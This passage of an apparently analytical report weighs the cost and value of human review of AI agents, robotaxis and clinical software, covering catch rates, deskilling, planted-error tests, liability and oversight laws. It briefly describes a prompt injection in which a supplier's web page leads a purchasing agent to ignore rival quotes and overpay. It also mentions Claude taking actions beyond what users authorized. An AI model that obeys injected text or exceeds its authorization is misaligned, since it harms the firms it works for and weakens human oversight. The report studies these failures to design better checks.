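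The study also shows that A can grow. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, or about $19 for each pull request. That would pay for almost 12 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered the cost of running models negligible compared with the cost of experts, but this may no longer be true for short programming tasks. The company put no limit on AI spending, so others may pay less.

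Other figures suggest the pressure is widespread. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's count of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents in June 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 18,000 people full time. The paper also cites Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Between each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 percent. The review time is also elapsed time, and Faros has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for tracking developers' work.

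The trend is different in public GitHub projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, about the same as for human pull requests. For 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that counts as independent review, agents' code gets more of it than human code does; otherwise it gets less. Either way, the developer's reading time belongs in M, even if the firm's records show no reviewer.

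Some review time is becoming harder to measure. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for one of its projects, and its developers review changes while talking to the agent. A firm that works this way has no separate record of review and would have to ask developers to log their time.

### Why a faster agent needs more reviewers

Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to produce a document and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Checking is 14 percent of the total time. If a new model cuts the agent's time to 5 minutes, checking becomes 67 percent. The agent is 12 times faster, but the whole process is only 4.7 times faster, taking 15 minutes instead of 70. Cutting the agent's time again, to one minute, would save four more minutes.

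These figures assume that a reviewer is free as soon as the document is ready. An agent that takes 60 minutes per document and runs day and night produces 24 a day, which take one reviewer four hours to check. An agent that takes 5 minutes produces 288, which take six reviewers a full eight-hour day. If a firm buys the faster agent and keeps one reviewer, it can check only 48 documents a day, and the backlog grows by 240 a day.

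The two cases have the same review cost per document but differ in how much of the agent's capacity the firm can use. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula for robots, one person can supervise seven of the slow agents but only one and a half of the fast ones. A faster agent needs checking more often, whereas a better robotaxi requests help less often.

### Where the comparison with vehicles holds

The same break-even condition applies to agents and vehicles. Paying someone to read every report is like paying an observer to ride in every truck, and escalating doubtful cases is like remote assistance. Reviewers and remote assistants can both face a surge when one fault affects every case or vehicle at once. If a software update makes an agent flag every invoice as doubtful, the whole day's invoices go to reviewers who normally see a tenth of them.

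The amount of human work per unit varies widely between applications. Remote assistance costs Waymo roughly 6 percent of what a driver would, whereas reviewing a task in the GDPval analysis cost 24 percent as much as doing it. Judging a report can even take as long as writing it if the reviewer has to repeat the research.

When an agent stops and needs human help, its work can often wait, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block a road. An office can leave the night's reports for the day shift and move work from busy hours to quiet ones, so it needs fewer spare staff than a robotaxi company. Fifteen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues examined could work without anyone waiting for an immediate answer. Operators of the other five, which included agents that talk to customers on the phone, have to plan for busy periods much as a robotaxi company does.

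Failures are harder to count in office work than in driving, because people notice when a car stops, but a report with a false figure looks like any other report. Wang and colleagues found that only 31 percent of the failed runs they studied included any warning of a problem along the way. A firm that estimates p from an agent's requests for help will therefore underestimate it, and the failures it misses will add to E.

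The advantage of being able to wait also disappears when the agent takes an action the firm may be unable to reverse, such as making a payment. A person has to approve each such action in advance, so if payments must go out at night, the firm has to pay somebody to work then.

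## Testing whether the human check works

A firm that pays someone to approve payments at night benefits only if that person would stop a bad payment. The firm can work out the cost of the check from timesheets, but to work out its value, it also has to run tests to find what share of errors the person catches.

### What a review is worth

For an average unit of work,

value of review = errors caught × loss avoided − good units rejected × cost of each rejection

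The loss avoided is what the error would have cost, minus the cost of putting it right.

Suppose 5 percent of units contain an error and catching one avoids a loss of $100. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors saves $4 per unit, and one who catches 20 percent saves $1. If the review costs $2 per unit, only the first reviewer is worth paying for, because a reviewer must catch 40 percent of the errors to break even.

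Wrong rejections can cancel this gain. If the better reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the good units and redoing each costs $20, the value falls by 95 cents to $3.05. If the reviewer rejects 11 percent of them, the value falls to $1.91 and the review loses money, even though the reviewer catches four errors in five.

Review is also worth less when the machine makes fewer mistakes. If only 1 percent of units have errors, the reviewer who catches 80 percent of those errors saves 80 cents per unit but still costs $2.

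### What approval rates show

The best public figures on how often people approve an AI agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For a long time, it asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

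Neither number measures how well people check. If 3 percent of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. A reviewer who rejects 3 percent at random also approves 97 percent, but catches only 3 percent of the bad ones.

Anthropic suspects inattention, partly because users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users probably read plans more closely than routine commands, but they may also reject more plans because a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

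Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still pay attention but supervise differently.

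The interruptions show that somebody is watching some of the time, but they are weak evidence about safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. A firm that lists approval as a safeguard should also check its employees' settings because, by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

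### Attention over a long session

Planting a known error shows whether people are reading what they approve. For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

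Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At the example's prices, those catch rates are worth 85 and 25 cents per unit, well below the $2 cost of review.

The decline is consistent with the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, but it could also arise because testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. That would make the late results look worse even if nobody's attention had slipped. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people would catch more if errors were common.

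Anthropic also had a product to promote, its auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers' check to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate to 89.6 percent. In the example, a person who adds so little to an automated check is worth about 3 cents per unit.

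The automated check may do worse on real work. In the earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorized. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, though most of the paid testers evidently were not reviewing carefully.

### Deferring to the machine

Even an attentive reviewer may accept a machine's mistakes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people using an imperfect aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its bad advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

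Disagreeing with the AI can also be risky for the reviewer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer.

People may look less carefully when a machine is also checking, as the fact-checkers did in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky when the AI was nearly certain. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible example with real patients. It covers four Polish clinics where doctors examine the large intestine with a camera. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

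Before they had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. With the software on, the figure was 25.3 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but randomized trials had led people to expect an increase of about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors searched less carefully because the software was searching too.

Or the software may have contributed very little. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that a similar system made no significant difference at her own hospital unit, where doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients when they used it and 41.8 percent when they didn't. The average can be equally disappointing whether doctors ignore the software or rely on it too much.

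### Skills that fade without practice

The Polish study is better known for finding that doctors detected adenomas in a smaller share of patients when working without the software after it was introduced. The 19 doctors, all experienced, performed 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and 648 without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and the decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

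That is a relative fall of about a fifth. If the better reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, the review would be worth about $3.15 per unit instead of $4.00, which would still cover its cost.

The software may not be the cause. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what they found. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

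Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before using the software and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but those who had found the fewest polyps did few of the later examinations, and the increase almost disappears after accounting for which doctor did each examination.

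The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, which would point to a change in habits more than a loss of skill. Even a temporary decline is a problem when a system fails without warning, because the people who take over will still have their current habits. The evidence is also limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

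Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and some of their skills seem to fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control stayed strong even when they said they rarely practiced. Inside Science reports that they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the plane's position. Most fallback jobs in an office consist of that kind of mental work.

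A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), is less reassuring about manual control. Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance much better than total flying experience did. But the researchers did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result.

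### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

If skill needs practice, somebody has to pay for it. Gan and Gan model how much an organization would choose to keep when an automated checker does part of the checking. The share of errors it catches is

share caught = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the strength of the checker, which drops to zero during an outage. The 0.25 stands for what people without special training would notice. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability, and 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5 percent of good units.

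Each period, 15 percent of the skill fades, and the organization can pay for practice and training to replace it. The organization chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. The table shows the result after a long time without outages.

| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Caught while checker works | Caught when outage begins | Caught ten periods later |
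|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, raising K from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase the catch rate only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent while the checker works. At the prices in the earlier example, the extra skill is then worth 3 cents per unit, compared with $2.68 per unit at the start of an outage. On average, it is worth about 56 cents per unit if the checker is out 20 percent of the time, and about 6 cents if it is out 1 percent of the time. A manager who lets the skill decline may therefore be making a sensible decision on cost.

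The strong checker also gives better results over a long history that includes outages. The organization using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one using the weak checker. But the first organization's weakness during outages matters to anyone who requires a minimum catch rate at all times. Guaranteeing that it catches at least 50 percent of errors during outages would raise its costs by about 15 percent.

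An organization can't meet a minimum skill requirement by promising to retrain people after an outage begins. If 10 percent of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organization has to start with 37 percent more skill than the minimum.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how fast this kind of skill fades in office work. The model assumes the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, far more often than most software is. It also assumes that people notice an outage at once, that errors are no more common during one, and that reviewers and the checker provide independent evidence. If both rely on the same faulty reference, their strengths can't simply be added. In some jobs a good tool makes human skill more valuable, which can reverse the result.

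### Tests an operator can run

The costs in this table assume that an ordinary review costs $2, preparing a planted error costs $10 and staff cost $60 an hour.

| Test | Cost | A bad result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted errors | $1,200 | Reviewers catch fewer than 40 |
| Blind second review of 1,000 units | $2,000 | The first reviewer caught fewer than 40% of the errors the second one finds |
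| 20 takeover drills, each using half an hour of two people's time | $1,200, plus delayed work | Someone takes longer than the system can safely wait |

All three together cost $4,400, or about 2 percent of what a firm pays to review 100,000 units a year.

**Planted errors.** The operator mixes known errors into ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers reject. Twenty are usually enough to tell a reviewer who catches 80 percent from one who catches 20 percent, but detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent takes about 300 planted errors before the drop and 300 after. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real errors, and the operator needs a reliable way to remove any that get through. Planting too many could inflate the catch rate, since reviewers who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than usual.

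The same method can measure deference if reviewers check one set of cases with the machine's verdict and a similar set without it. In Gan and Gan's model, the medium checker alone would catch about 80 percent of errors, its reviewers alone would catch 50 percent, and together they should catch 91 percent. If they catch only 80 percent together, the reviewers add nothing to the checker's work.

**Blind second review.** Planted errors cover only the kinds that somebody thought of. To look for other kinds, a second person checks a random sample of finished work without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the machine's. The sample has to include units that the first reviewer rejected. If the second reviewer finds 40 errors and the first had caught 10 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 25 percent, and probably between 14 and 40. The true rate is lower if both reviewers tend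 to miss the same errors. This test works poorly when errors are rare, because 1,000 units with an error rate of 0.5 percent contain only about five errors.

**Timed takeover drills.** The operator switches off the machine, or simulates a failure, and measures how long it takes someone to make the right decision. Vehicle operators can do this in a simulator or on a closed course. Twenty successful drills in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent, so a dangerous job needs many more. It helps to announce only some of the drills, because people who do well only when they expect one have kept the skill but lost the habit of paying attention. People who do badly in both kinds of drill need practice.

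Skill can fade between tests, so some industries also require regular practice. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job, to keep an active license. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision. Gan and Gan report that airlines had a looser arrangement for manual flying. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged manual flying in 2013, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did it.

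How an operator uses the results can affect whether people practice at all. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. Reviewers who expect punishment for every planted error they miss can easily protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. That raises their catch rate but also the number of good units they send back, so the operator has to measure both.

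## Deciding whether to reduce or remove human checks

As machines get cheaper, the people who check their work make up a larger share of the total cost, which can create pressure to reduce or remove even a check that catches most errors.

### How cheaper machines change the incentive

Suppose review costs $2 per unit (M), 10 percent of units need a rescue (p), and each rescue costs $12 (F). Human work then costs $3.20 per unit. The table shows what happens when the machine's own cost (A) falls from $4.00 to $0.40.

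| | Expensive machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| People | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Total | $7.20 | $3.60 |
| People's share of the total | 44% | 89% |
| Total compared with a rival that employs nobody | 1.8 times | 9 times |

Removing the people saves $3.20 in both cases, so the cheaper machine gives a firm with a fixed amount of work no more reason to remove them. The pressure to do so comes from competition. A manager who had to cut costs by a dollar could once try to cut it all from the machine's $4.00 cost. The cheaper machine costs only 40 cents, so at least 60 cents of the cut has to come from spending on people.

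Cheap automation also lets firms without reviewers serve customers who would pay too little to cover the cost of human review. If a shop would pay $1 to have an invoice checked, a fully automated firm can make a profit at that price, while the firm with reviewers would lose $2.60 per invoice.

Human checks also make growth harder. At $60 an hour, a $2 review takes two minutes, so 10,000 units a day keep about 42 reviewers busy full time. Ten times the volume needs about 417 reviewers, whereas a rival without human checks only has to rent more computing. The rival is also faster, because a document that took the machine ten seconds doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

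A cheaper model may also be a better one, in which case fewer checks might be justified. A lower price alone doesn't justify them.

### The firm's decision rule

Without people, more errors reach customers and nobody rescues the failed units. A firm that considers only its own accounts removes the people if

share of the added loss the firm bears × added loss < M + pF

Suppose removing human checks saves a firm $3.20 per unit but adds an average loss of $6 per unit, of which the firm bears 40 percent, or $2.40. The firm removes the checks and gains 80 cents per unit. Customers and others lose $3.60, so society loses $2.80 overall. The firm would keep the checks only if it bore more than 53 percent of the added loss.

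If a better model cut the added loss to $2.50, removing the human checks would save society 70 cents per unit.

A firm should also decide on review and rescue separately. Suppose the machine reports its own failures, and $5 of the $6 loss comes from failed units that nobody rescues. Rescue costs $1.20 and saves the firm $2, so the firm should keep it. Review costs $2 and prevents only $1 of loss, of which the firm bears 40 cents. If the firm drops only review, it gains $1.60, twice what it would gain by dropping both, and society gains $1 instead of losing $2.80.

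### Liability, insurance and reputation

Liability makes a firm bear more of the loss, but only if the victim can trace the loss to the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before anyone looks at the monthly review. The supplier, the model's developer and the firm that let the agent buy unsupervised all contributed to the loss. Without a record of what the agent read and did, a court could hardly divide the blame among them.

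Srivastava and Sah suggest dividing liability according to what each party controls. The developer would be liable mainly for how often the system fails, and the firm using it for how often a failure gets past the controls. A firm that removed its reviewers would then pay for much of the resulting harm.

Courts can also hold companies further from the accident liable. According to Fong, the US Supreme Court has ruled that freight brokers can be liable for crashes caused by carriers they book. Brokers therefore have a reason to ask how a carrier supervises its trucks, even if they own no trucks.

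Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a premium that managers see every year. Srivastava and Sah propose basing premiums on a firm's controls as well as its model's accuracy, so that removing a check would immediately raise the premium. But liability insurance covers only claims against the firm. If customers absorb $3.60 of a $6 loss without making a claim, the premium will not reflect that $3.60.

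Reputation discourages failures best when customers can see them and know which company is responsible. A stalled robotaxi has a company's name on it, but a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for years. A failure can also hurt competitors, as when Beijing suspended new permits after Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan.

How much a fine encourages compliance depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Under Darapaneni and colleagues' rule, a firm complies if compliance costs less than that chance multiplied by the sum of the fine and the reputational loss. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. The firm therefore complies if it estimates the chance of getting caught at more than about 2.9 percent.

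In Gan and Gan's model, an organization that bears only part of the harm from errors also keeps less skilled reviewers. With the medium-strength checker, an organization that bears all of the harm keeps enough skill to catch 50 percent of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm catches only 23 percent. The second organization may still employ reviewers, so an outsider who only counted them could miss the difference.

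### A model of the best level of oversight

Srivastava and Sah's Bayesian model, published in February 2026, covers the options between full human review and none. It rates a system's automation from 0 to 1 on three measures: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. The highest of the three is the system's overall rating, so a system that needs approval for every action still rates as highly automated if nobody would discover an error for a month.

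A firm should increase automation until the next small step would add as much expected loss as it saves in running and oversight costs. The best level of automation is lower when failures are common or expensive, or when oversight is cheap.

In one example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000.

| | Little oversight | Human review |
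|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that do harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |
| Cost of the added oversight | none | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,275,000 | $325,000 |

Spending $100,000 on oversight avoids $1.05 million of losses. Srivastava and Sah made up all of these numbers, including the reviewers' success rate, which is far higher than that of Anthropic's paid testers. But less successful reviewers could still cover their cost, because at $50,000 per failure they need to prevent only two more failures a month.

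The result is more sensitive to the size of the loss. If each harmful failure cost less than about $4,800, even these reviewers would cost more than they saved. The lender would also save money by dropping the review if it bore less than 9.5 percent of the loss.

The model is Bayesian in that a firm can start with an estimate and revise it as incidents accumulate. Suppose the lender gives the 15 percent estimate the same weight as a record of 20 failures, 3 of which did harm. If it then records 20 more failures and 9 of them do harm, the revised estimate is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. This doubles the expected loss under human review to $450,000 a month.

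To do this, the lender has to record failures that reviewers caught as well as those that did harm. Public incident databases can't supply the caught failures, because they mostly contain failures that attracted attention. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a proper test of their model, which nobody has carried out, would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation.

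The model also assumes that a system fails equally often at every level of automation. But a firm might test a system more carefully before letting it run alone, or less carefully, as Srivastava and Sah suspect Knight Capital did. The model does not separate the firm's losses from other people's, so a firm that enters only its own losses will choose too little oversight.

### Alternatives to removing the check

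A firm can often save most of the cost of review and keep most of the benefit. The next table assumes that 5 percent of units contain an error and that stopping an error saves $100. Full review costs $2 per unit and stops 80 percent of errors. The figures for the alternatives are made up, but the last column shows how bad each alternative would have to be for full review to be better.

| Arrangement | Cost per unit | Errors stopped | Net value per unit | Worse than full review if |
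|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | $2.00 | 80% | $2.00 | |
| People review the 30% the machine is least sure of | $0.60 | 64% | $2.60 | those units contain under 65% of the errors |
| People review a random 20% | $0.40 | 16% | $0.40 | always, at these prices |
| A second model reviews everything | $0.10 | 60% | $2.90 | it stops under 42% |
| People can undo errors, at $20 each | $0.10 | 60% | $2.30 | they undo under 53% |
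| Better tools halve review time | $1.00 | 70% | $2.50 | reviewers stop under 60% |
| Reviewers earn half as much | $1.00 | 65% | $2.25 | they stop under 60% |

Escalating uncertain cases to people is among the best-supported approaches. In the fact-checking experiment, it cut human time by about two thirds without lowering accuracy. It fails when the machine is confident but wrong, as every system was at times in the intensive-care audits. A firm also has to reset the confidence level below which cases are escalated whenever it changes models.

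Random sampling stops few isolated errors, but it can catch an error that repeats. If an agent makes the same mistake on every invoice, a reviewer who sees one in five will usually meet it within the first ten. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for how much to review when unreviewed errors make one another worse. In this report's notation, the cost per action is

M(1 − u) + hu(1 + ku)

Here u is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action on its own, and k measures how much that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. Total cost is lowest when u is (M − h) / 2kh, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. The table uses their value of 1.5 for k and a review cost, M, of $2.

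| Harm per unreviewed action (h) | Best share to review | Cost at that share | Review everything | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 22% | $1.46 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| $0.80 | 50% | $1.70 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.60 | 92% | $1.98 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

Partial review saves 30 cents in the middle row and almost nothing in the others, so a firm that can't estimate h precisely loses little by choosing between full review and none. But choosing the wrong one can be expensive. If h is $1.60, a firm that bears 40 percent of the harm would review 29 percent of actions instead of 92 percent, which raises the total cost from $1.98 to $2.92. The formula assumes reviewers catch everything. Darapaneni and colleagues also say nobody has measured h or k in a real deployment.

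Review by a second model is cheap, and it can outperform inattentive human review, as it did in Anthropic's test. But two models can make the same mistake. If a second model normally catches 80 percent of errors but relies on the same faulty source as the first for a quarter of them, it catches only 60 percent. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker alone on new cases from current work, which can reveal a failed checker before anyone notices the damage.

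Adding models can create more errors. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent in a chain loses 3 percent of what the user intended, a chain of five loses 14 percent and a chain of ten loses 26 percent. At least one check in the chain should therefore use an independent source, such as the bank's own record of a payment.

Limits on what a machine can do are useful when nobody can review each action in time. If each of the purchasing agent's forty orders was at its 50,000-rupee spending limit, the firm overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. A daily review would have stopped the agent after about two orders, when the firm had overpaid by about 17,000 rupees. Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million instead of $440 million.

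Such limits fail when the first action does the damage, such as when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person. An undo button also does not help if nobody notices the error in time to use it.

Better tools can show reviewers where each figure came from or what has changed since the last version. On GDPval's tasks, where an expert's review cost $86, halving review time would save $43 per task. But a tool can also encourage reviewers to accept the machine's answer, or take up their time without making them more accurate.

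Using cheaper labor, as Waymo does with its assistants in the Philippines, saves money immediately. This approach fails if the new reviewers lack local knowledge or take longer, and the saving disappears if their wages rise or a law requires the work to be done domestically.

A firm whose automated checker breaks down can also tell its people to reject anything doubtful. In Gan and Gan's model, the organization with the strongest checker then catches 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5, even though its people are no more skilled. But it also rejects 20 percent of good units instead of 5. If redoing each one costs $20, the stricter rule adds $2.85 in costs per unit and prevents about $1.46 in losses. At that redo cost, the rule pays only when an error costs about $200 or more.

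### Firms that removed people or brought them back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm reversing its move away from human workers. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The case supports the idea that concern about cost can lead a firm to cut too much human work, but Klarna had replaced the people who did the work, which is a bigger step than removing those who check it.

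Pressure to produce more can reduce review even when no one decides to remove it, as happened at the software company that set out to double its code output. Removing a check can also shift part of the work to someone else, as when Presto dropped its off-site agents and left the difficult orders to restaurant staff. Firms also change human checks for reasons other than wages. Waymo cut its cars' requests for confirmation to prevent delays, and Aurora brought observers back because Paccar asked. None of the firms has published both what it saved and how its losses changed, so an outsider can't tell whether it met the condition for removal.

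A firm deciding whether to remove human checks should include the cost of reversing the decision. In the example at the start of this section, handling 100,000 units a year takes about three full-time employees, who cost $320,000. If the firm dismisses them and later has to recruit and train replacements at $50,000 each, it loses nearly half of a year's saving, in addition to any losses from errors made in the meantime. Reducing review in stages, while continuing to measure errors, avoids much of this risk.

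### Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act largely lets the firm decide how much work humans do. As Gan and Gan summarize it, Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to defer to a machine. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

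These rules do not yet apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to December 2, 2027. These uses include some systems in employment and education. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms could follow to show compliance. By October they had published only one standard, on quality management.

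*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment delayed the requirements for high-risk systems but left them excessive. A system bought now without human oversight may look cheap until late 2027 and then need people to oversee it, so the buyer's forecast should include their cost from that date.

**Driverless trucks.** In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a person in the cab of driverless trucks, by 36 votes to 2 in the Senate and 69 to 4 in the Assembly. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he considered existing law sufficient. He vetoed a similar bill the next year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance (2026). In April 2026 the state began allowing heavy driverless trucks on its roads with a permit.

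Unions have continued the campaign elsewhere. In March 2026 the Teamsters (2026) asked Colorado lawmakers to let voters decide whether automated trucks over 26,000 pounds need a human operator. In The Trucker's *Teamsters call on Texas lawmakers to support driverless vehicle bill*, a union leader defended a Texas bill as common sense but also spoke of drivers' mortgages and medical bills. By contrast, Fong reports that a transportation bill in Congress would override state laws on driverless trucks.

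*Embracing the future*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the real purpose of these bills is to protect jobs. At a driver's average pay and mileage, a required observer costs about $88,000 per truck each year. Protecting jobs may be a legitimate purpose, but a legislature that mainly wants to protect drivers' incomes should compare the requirement with other ways of spending the same money on drivers. If it wants to prevent crashes, it needs evidence of how many an observer prevents.

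**Robotaxis.** China used to require about one remote operator for every three cars, and California almost set a fixed ratio too. The table shows the estimated cost to Waymo of applying such ratios to its whole fleet, assuming $30 an hour and 20 mph.

| Rule | Cost per mile if only moving cars count | Cost per mile if every car counts |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant per 3 cars | 50 cents | $1.26 |
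| One assistant per 5 cars | 30 cents | 76 cents |
| Waymo's actual staffing | 9 cents | 9 cents |

An ordinary driver would cost $1.50 per mile at the same wage, so the strictest version would remove most of the labor saving.

The April version of California's Senate Bill 1246 required one assistant for every three robotaxis, with a $5,000 fine for each violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). It also required assistants to live in the United States and hold a California driver's license. A company could have lost its permit after three violations, which would probably have deterred companies more than the fines.

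By June the ratio was one to five. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to seven each. People with only three tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene unnecessarily. The finding is evidence against the original ratio, but it concerns people who watch vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants answer requests instead, so the finding doesn't show that seven cars is the most they can handle.

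The July version dropped the ratio and instead required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The version sent to Newsom, as summarized in Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, requires remote drivers to work in the United States, gives first responders an on-site contact, and penalizes a company whose car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

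IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and reports that stronger requirements for operator support begin in 2028. The fine alone would not justify a large reserve of assistants, because the 92 extra people needed to handle three times as many requests would cost Waymo $24 million a year, equal to 2,400 maximum fines.

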